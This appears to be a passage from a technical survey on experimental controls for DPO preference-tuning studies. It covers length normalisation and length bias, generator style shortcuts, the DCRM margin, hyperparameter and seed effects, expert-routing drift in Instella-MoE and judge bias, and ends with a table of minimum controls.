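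The usual correction, which *Limite 1B* (2026) sets out, is to divide each implicit reward by the response's number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\big[\ell_\theta(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Both sides of the example now contribute equally. The $\beta$ values are not comparable with those in standard DPO. *Limite 1B* uses a $\beta$ of 5, which for a 50-token response gives each token the same coefficient as a standard $\beta$ of 0.1.

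Dividing by length also gives each token in a long response a smaller push than each token in a short one. GRPO has the same length bias, which lengthens answers in negative-only training and, as *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* points out, shortens them in positive-only training. Two single-signal runs can therefore differ in answer length because of how the loss handles length. Average log-probabilities in a training log also depend on length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that models predict the later tokens of a response more confidently, which raises the average for long responses. Comparing each response's average with its own value at the start of training is safer.

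Checking the preference pairs for a length bias is not enough, because training can lengthen answers far more than the pairs would suggest. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF, where chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long. Its implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers written by DPO models.

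To reduce this effect, Park and colleagues added a length term to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50, and one whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter starts at 0.62. The model therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the preference. Some of the resulting models had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarisation than standard DPO models that were trained with a higher $\beta$ and wrote equally short answers. The comparison controls for length but not for distance from the reference model, which was greater for the models with the higher win rates.

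Later work suggests that corrections for length can go too far or fail. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several methods on MultiPref, a dataset with human preference labels. In an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO made answers 68 tokens longer than the reference model's. Park and colleagues' loss removed most of that increase, but the model's implicit reward then favoured shorter responses more than the annotators did. SamPO, which computes the margin from equal numbers of tokens in the two responses, produced even longer answers than DPO. The judge ranked the methods in order of answer length, from longest to shortest. BA-DPO scored 6.1 and DPO 6.5, but the difference could reflect worse answers or just shorter ones. An improvement is easier to interpret when answers get shorter, because a judge's preference for longer answers cannot explain it. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*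 (2024) reports such an improvement, with outputs 10–40% shorter than those of earlier methods.

The standard control for length during evaluation is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, but choosing it over the raw win rate can reverse a conclusion. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs that always favoured one model's responses over another's. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.6% to 13.3%, while the raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. Reporting both win rates and the average answer length lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction. Geng and colleagues also had to allow for length when GPT-4o relabelled their small-model pairs. The resulting model wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which probably explains its low length-controlled score.

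Penalising length can also make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token. As they strengthened the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Runs without the penalty stayed near the starting level on both measures, so the penalty caused the change. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change, so a developer who tested only MMLU would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published bias corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out replacing one bias with another. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the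 trained model's own answers.

### Style when two models write every pair

When delta learning uses one fixed model for the chosen responses and another for the rejected ones, any trait that distinguishes the two models' responses predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to quality.

Curci and colleagues derived how well a single feature predicts the label. Suppose that a share $p_c$ of chosen responses and a share $p_r$ of rejected ones contain some surface feature, such as bullet points. A classifier sees only whether each response has the feature. It picks the one that does as the chosen response, and guesses if both or neither do. Its accuracy is

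$$\text{Acc} = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, only the chosen response has the feature in 63% of pairs. Both have it in 27% and neither has it in 7%, and in these pairs the classifier guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 63% + 17% = 80%. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, the classifier reverses its rule, so only the size of the difference matters. The derivation assumes that the two models write independently, but the result holds without that assumption. Accuracy is one half plus half the difference between how often only the chosen response has the feature and how often only the rejected one does, and that difference always equals $p_c - p_r$.

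Adding prompts answered by the same two models doesn't change this accuracy. A dataset-wide average can also hide the problem. If the rates are 0.8 and 0.2 on mathematics prompts but 0.2 and 0.8 on an equal number of chat prompts, the feature looks uninformative overall, yet a model that recognises the topic can still predict 80% of the labels. When many models supply both chosen and rejected responses, their habits partly cancel, but a habit that stronger models generally share, such as writing longer answers, does not.

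To test the effect of such habits, Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT. The model gained 4.80 points when trained on the original data, which came from many models, and lost an average of 0.14 points when trained on single pairs. Results for the five single-pair datasets ranged from -0.88 to +0.67. Reward accuracy during training, averaged over several trained models, was about 27% higher with single pairs than with the original data. The models trained on single pairs had therefore learned to tell chosen from rejected responses more reliably, but they improved less on the benchmarks.

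Length was one obvious cue. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% for chosen responses in the original dataset. But OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference and still gave poor results. For responses to GSM8K problems, a classifier that saw only eleven formatting features, such as bold text and answer markers, reached an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another pair of models. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so 50% is guessing.)

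This evidence is consistent with a style shortcut but does not prove one. The two conditions used responses from different models, so the responses may also have differed in quality, and larger quality differences would make pairs easier to rank. A judge also chose the preferred responses in the original data, so its bias may have contributed. A further experiment partly separates these causes by using responses from nine models and choosing the preferred response by the generators' benchmark results instead of a judge. The table gives changes in average score over seven benchmarks.

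| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-IT | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more varied generators closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap in three models and none of it in the fourth. Most of the original data's advantage therefore probably came from the judge or the particular responses. Geng and colleagues' success with Tülu also shows that using a single pair of generators does not always hurt.

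Huang and Goyal provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the same response pairs and changed only the labels. Each pair contained one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. When a reward model labelled the pairs, it chose Gemma's response about 70% of the time, and training raised LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. When they always labelled Gemma's response as chosen, the win rate fell to 10.3%. Changing about 30% of the labels therefore lowered the win rate by almost ten points. Some of the drop may come from pairs in which Mistral's response was better, and some from Gemma's style. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for example, and the trained model learned to use more of them too.

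Reversing the labels also reverses the style contrast, so it does not control for style. A better check is to train a classifier to predict the labels from surface features before running DPO. If it predicts them well, the developer can put both responses into the same format, score them again to make sure their quality has not changed, and repeat the training.

Training on only the start of each response does not cleanly separate the effects of style and content. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) truncated the responses in three preference datasets. When reward models were trained on only the first half of each response, accuracy on a standard test rose from 65.96% to 72.16% for one dataset and stayed at about 75.9% for another. Opening phrases and formatting could predict which response was preferred, but so could a correct answer in the first sentence.

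### Reward difference relative to total difference

The distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which Huang and Goyal propose, measures how much of the difference between two responses is a difference in quality:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected one's, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between the responses in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Suppose two pairs both have a reward difference of 1, which makes the numerator 0.23. If the first pair has an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 20, its DCRM is 0.0019. If the second pair has distances of 500 and 100, its DCRM is 0.0004, about a fifth as much.

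Across the trained models, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate. The reward difference alone correlated at 0.43, and the two distances correlated at -0.51 and -0.55. Pairs that always favoured the stronger generator had the lowest DCRM. Choosing high-DCRM pairs from an existing pool also improved results.

DCRM is useful for choosing data, but a high value does not rule out a style shortcut. The denominator treats a corrected fact and an added emoji alike, and the reward model used for the numerator may score emojis highly. Long responses also tend to have larger edit distances. DCRM is also higher for pairs whose responses are close together, but Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar internal representations can cause likelihood displacement. Chosen log-probabilities are therefore worth logging when training on pairs selected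 this way.

### Tuning, distance, stopping point and seeds

Training settings can matter more than the whole preference-tuning stage. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart, meaning the best model's answer has an 84.5% chance of beating the worst model's. DPO's gain over the SFT checkpoint was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint. Each single-signal run therefore needs its own tuning.

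The best settings also changed with the dataset. Holding the learning rate and $\beta$ constant while varying one side of the pairs isolates the effect of that side at those settings, but the datasets could rank differently if each were trained with its own best settings. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which was in the range they searched for the original data, often badly damaged models trained on single pairs, so they extended the search down to $10^{-8}$ to make the comparison fairer.

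Validation loss is a poor way to choose settings. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the settings with the lowest loss were never close to the best, and for the smallest model they gave the worst chat results. The best settings can also differ between tests. For the 4B model, the best learning rate for general benchmarks was five times the best one for chat. A separate set of evaluation questions is a better guide if it resembles the test on which the developer wants to explain the gain. Checkpoints from the first 20–30% of training help to identify good settings, so tuning every run takes less compute.

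*Pre-DPO* (2025) tunes each method separately, searching for $\beta$ at a fixed learning rate and then for the learning rate. This is much fairer than copying settings, but the two searches are not independent. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that $\beta$ multiplies the gradient as well as setting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In a Qwen3-4B model trained with plain gradient descent, the KL divergence per token was 0.83 with $\beta = 0.002$ but only 0.54 with $\beta = 0.01$. At the smallest values the model barely changed, though Adam partly hides this effect of $\beta$ on the gradient.

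Equal losses do not mean equal distances from the reference model, because the loss depends on $\beta$ times the change in the plain margin. A change of 10 with $\beta = 0.1$ and a change of 100 with $\beta = 0.01$ both give a loss of 0.31. Kruzhilov found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. Matching runs by distance therefore requires measuring the KL divergence. Matching KL does not also match answer length. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two.

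Their experiments also show that the stopping point can reverse a result. On HH-RLHF, standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The length-regularised run was behind at first but improved steadily and finished ahead after two epochs. Developers should plot scores at several checkpoints, or fix a rule for choosing the checkpoint before seeing the test results.

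Random variation between training runs matters most for the interaction, which combines four scores. If scores from runs with different random seeds have a standard deviation of $s$, and each of the four conditions has $n$ runs, the interaction has a standard error of $2s/\sqrt n$. With $s = 0.5$ points and three runs per condition, that is 0.58 points. An interaction of one point would then be less than two standard errors from zero, even before counting error from the limited number of test questions. Taking the best seed in each condition would add a bias that this formula does not cover.

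### Expert routing in Instella-MoE

A fault elsewhere in the training system can also look like harm from the preference signal. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks called experts. In each layer, the router picks 6 of 64 experts, and two more process every token. To spread the work evenly, pretraining used a small extra loss and adjusted a bias for each expert after every step.

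The team ran DPO on pairs that preferred Qwen3-32B's reasoning to Qwen3-0.6B's. Training converged, but the model scored lower than its SFT checkpoint. The same recipe did not cause this problem in a dense model, which has no router. The load-balancing settings suited earlier training stages with much higher learning rates. DPO's peak learning rate was only $8 \times 10^{-8}$, so balancing could change the routing considerably while the preference loss changed the model only slightly.

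Liu and colleagues compared two DPO runs that differed only in whether load balancing was active. On average, 54% of tokens had a different top expert than in the SFT model with balancing, compared with only 5% without it. The overlap between the sets of six experts was 0.42 with balancing and 0.94 without it. With balancing off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning ability.

A developer who saw only the first run could have concluded that the pairs were useless or that suppression had damaged the model. One inexpensive safeguard is a run that multiplies the preference loss by zero but keeps every other part of the training system active. Any change in the model's scores during that run must have a cause other than the preference loss. Instella-MoE's routing would probably have drifted in such a run too.

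### Judges and verifiable tests

Win rates depend on the judge's preferences as well as the quality of the answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in its answers. They also randomised the order in which GPT-4 saw the two answers, since judges can favour an answer because of its position.

A second judge from another model family helps detect one judge's peculiarities. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine training settings with a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. The two rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for trained models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, but -0.27 for the 0.6B model, whose answers may have been too similar to rank reliably. The result of an attribution experiment on a very small model can therefore depend on the judge. Judges that agree closely may still share a preference for long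 answers.

An evaluator can measure a judge's preference for length directly. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. The same test works for a judge. If the judge prefers long wrong answers to short correct ones, the win rates it produces are weak evidence of quality.

Tasks that a program can check don't depend on a judge's taste, but they measure only some abilities. In Mahadik and colleagues' study, the average correlation between general benchmarks' rankings of training settings ranged from -0.10 to 0.27, depending on model size, so one such test can't stand in for the others. A program may also miss a correct answer that is not in the expected format. A sample of the answers marked wrong is therefore worth reading, especially when the run for one signal has changed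 the model's style.

### Minimum controls

| Possible cause | Minimum control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal lengths within pairs | Report changes in log-probability per token as well as in total, and repeat the run with a length-normalised loss | The longer response's signal did most of the work |
| Longer answers after training | Report answer length with raw and length-controlled win rates | A signal improved quality, when it only made answers longer |
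| A length penalty that creates a new bias | Measure confidence, sycophancy and open-ended accuracy in the model's own answers | Removing the length bias left only a gain in quality |
| Generator style | Test whether surface features predict the labels, then repeat with matched formatting or more generators | The quality difference within pairs caused the gain |
| Learning rate and $\beta$ | Tune every run separately with the same number of trials | The missing signal was essential, when the single-signal run had poor settings |
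| Distance from the reference model | Compare scores at equal measured KL divergence as well as at equal steps | One signal teaches better, when it only moved the model further |
| Stopping point | Plot several checkpoints or fix the selection rule in advance | A signal helps or harms in general, when its effect changes during training |
| Random variation | Repeat every condition with several seeds and report the spread | Two signals interact, when the runs differ only by chance |
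| Other parts of the training system | Run with the preference loss set to zero, and check expert routing where there is any | Suppression damaged the model |
| Judge bias | Use verifiable tasks and a second judge, and randomise answer order | Answers improved, when they only came closer to one judge's taste |
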